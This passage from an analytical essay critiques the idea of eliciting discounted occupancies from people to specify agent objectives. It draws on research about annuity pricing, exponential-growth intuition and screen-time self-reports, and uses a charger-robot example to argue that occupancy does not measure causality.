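The selling price is reasonably close to the actuarial value, but the buying price is less than a quarter of the selling price. People who asked for more when selling also tended to offer less when buying, so the gap doesn't come only from some people valuing annuities more than others. A general reluctance to give up what they already had doesn't explain the gap, because it remained in other versions where keeping the current pension unchanged wasn't an option, with medians of $12,500 for selling and $3,000 for buying.

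Some answers were extreme. More than 6% of people wouldn't sell for less than $200,000, which is over 160 years of payments, and 5% would pay no more than $1,500, which they would get back in 15 months. Answers also depended on which amounts people saw first. The gap between buying and selling prices was larger among people with less education, financial literacy and numeracy.

These errors are far larger than the 10% in the arithmetic above. If we treat the risk of death as part of the discount, 138 and 30 months correspond to discount factors of 0.993 and 0.967 per month. The same disagreement is then a gap of only 0.026, so inconsistency is easier to see in occupancies, although using them doesn't make people more consistent.

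People may do better with help. Bateman, Stevens and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to value annuities*, found that balanced information and repeated practice narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices among people who engaged with the task. An engineer who questions a few designers for an afternoon could provide both. But an annuity is a simple case because its owner goes from alive to dead only once, while the robot's owner has to allow for repeated trips to the charger and back.

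### Half-lives and compound growth

A per-step discount is hard to use because its effect compounds, and people are bad at compounding. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, asked 227 Swiss university students, none in mathematics or the natural sciences, to estimate by intuition how a disease would spread from 974 cases over 30 days. Half the students received the daily growth rate, and the others the equivalent doubling time.

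| Growth described as | Correct answer | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| 9% per day | 13,000 | 5,000 |
| Doubling every 8 days | 13,000 | 15,000 |
| 26% per day | 1,000,000 | 15,000 |
| Doubling every 3 days | 1,000,000 | 256,000 |

The doubling times helped a lot, but most students still guessed too low at the faster rate. More than 80% of each group thought that other participants had underestimated the growth, so knowing about the problem wasn't enough to prevent it.

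People should find "a reward loses half its weight every 70 days" easier to use than "a reward loses 1% of its weight per day", because a half-life describes discounting the way a doubling time describes growth. This is an inference, since Schonger and Sele tested only growth. Discount weights also stay between 0 and 1, which limits the absolute error of a guess.

In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, some participants estimated how many cases slower growth would avoid, and others estimated how much time it would gain. The participants who underestimated were those estimating cases. This may be a reason to ask people for answers in units of time, such as occupancy, but it applies equally to half-lives.

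### Judging how much time something takes

A person who states an occupancy also has to judge how much time the agent will spend in a state, and the evidence on how well people can do this is mixed. The psychologists Lynn Hasher and Rose Zacks argued that people keep track of how often events occur with little effort, which would help with counting visits. But people often underestimate how long their own tasks will take, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called the planning fallacy.

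People's estimates of their phone use can be checked directly, because the phone records the actual time. According to *Self‐Reported Versus Objectively Logged Social Media Use*, a meta-analysis found an average correlation of only 0.38 between the time people said they spent on digital media and the time their devices logged. In one study of weekly social media use on iPhones, the correlation was 0.04. *Stress and Mood Associations With Smartphone Use in University Students* cites a meta-analysis in which fewer than 10% of estimates were within 5% of the logged time.

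The errors also tend to go in one direction, so averaging wouldn't remove them. In *Likes and impulsivity*, 71% of participants overestimated their screen time and 17% underestimated it. Only 12% gave a range that contained the correct figure, even though the ranges were as wide as "1.5 to 2 hours per day". Asking people often about their recent use doesn't solve the problem. In *Experience sampling self-reports of social media use have comparable predictive validity*, adolescents reported about 14 minutes of social media per hour, while their phones recorded six.

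Phone use may be unusually hard to estimate, because it consists of many short episodes that people barely notice. People could probably estimate their time at the office much more accurately. But these participants were estimating their own past behaviour without discounting, whereas Pitis's proposal requires people to estimate discounted future occupancy, often for a machine.

### Can people report predictions they have stored?

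Pitis treats evidence that people store multi-step predictions as a reason to expect occupancies to be easy to elicit. This assumes that people can report what they have stored. Researchers inferred the predictions from choices, response times and brain activity. In some of the experiments, participants didn't know there was any structure to learn. Someone can slow down at an unexpected picture without being able to say how many discounted visits they had expected.

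People also have no stored predictions for a new robot under an untried policy. They would have to imagine its behaviour step by step, which a stored M is supposed to make unnecessary. Even if they could report a prediction, it would include whatever discount the brain used to learn it, which may differ from the one they would choose on reflection.

Experimenters could test this with small changes to existing tasks. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* ended each condition by asking participants how much reward they expected from each of the first two doors, which is a question about value. Experimenters could also ask how many times out of ten a door would lead to a particular room, then check whether the answers matched the predictions inferred from participants' choices. To introduce discounting, they could shrink rewards by a known amount at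 each step. If people can report their stored predictions, then after a change in transitions their answers should be wrong in the same way as their choices.

### Does occupancy measure causality?

Pitis also calls occupancy an interpretable measure of causality. In the paper on source traces, Pitis suggests that an agent could use M to answer questions such as "What is likely to cause X?" and "What are the likely effects of Y?", but leaves the details to future work. If occupancy does measure causality, people could use what they know about causes and effects when they state occupancies.

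M(i,j) doesn't measure how much i causes j, because it is large whenever the agent spends a lot of time in j, whether or not i is the reason. In the earlier example where the workshop robot tries once to reach the charger from the corridor, its expected occupancy is 2.19 discounted steps at the charger and 5.39 at the workbench. The workbench figure is larger even though heading for the charger reduces time at the workbench. If the robot had headed directly to the workbench, it would have had 7.01 discounted steps there.

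To measure an effect, we have to compare what follows from different actions:

| First action from the corridor | Charger | Workbench |
|---|---|---|
| Head for the charger | 2.19 | 5.39 |
| Head for the workbench | 1.15 | 7.01 |
| Effect of choosing the charger | +1.04 | −1.62 |

The differences have the signs we would expect, but they still depend on the robot's policy because they include everything it does after its first action. If the robot always went straight from the charger back to work, it would lose less working time on a detour to the charger.

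Comparing states instead of actions can mislead even when we subtract one state's occupancies from another's. Suppose a warning light comes on shortly before the robot runs low on battery. The occupancy of the charger is then higher from "working, light on" than from "working, light off", but switching the light on by hand wouldn't send the robot to the charger. We can't tell from a matrix learned by watching the robot whether the light is a warning or a cause. We would have to switch the light on and see what the robot does, or already know how the light works.
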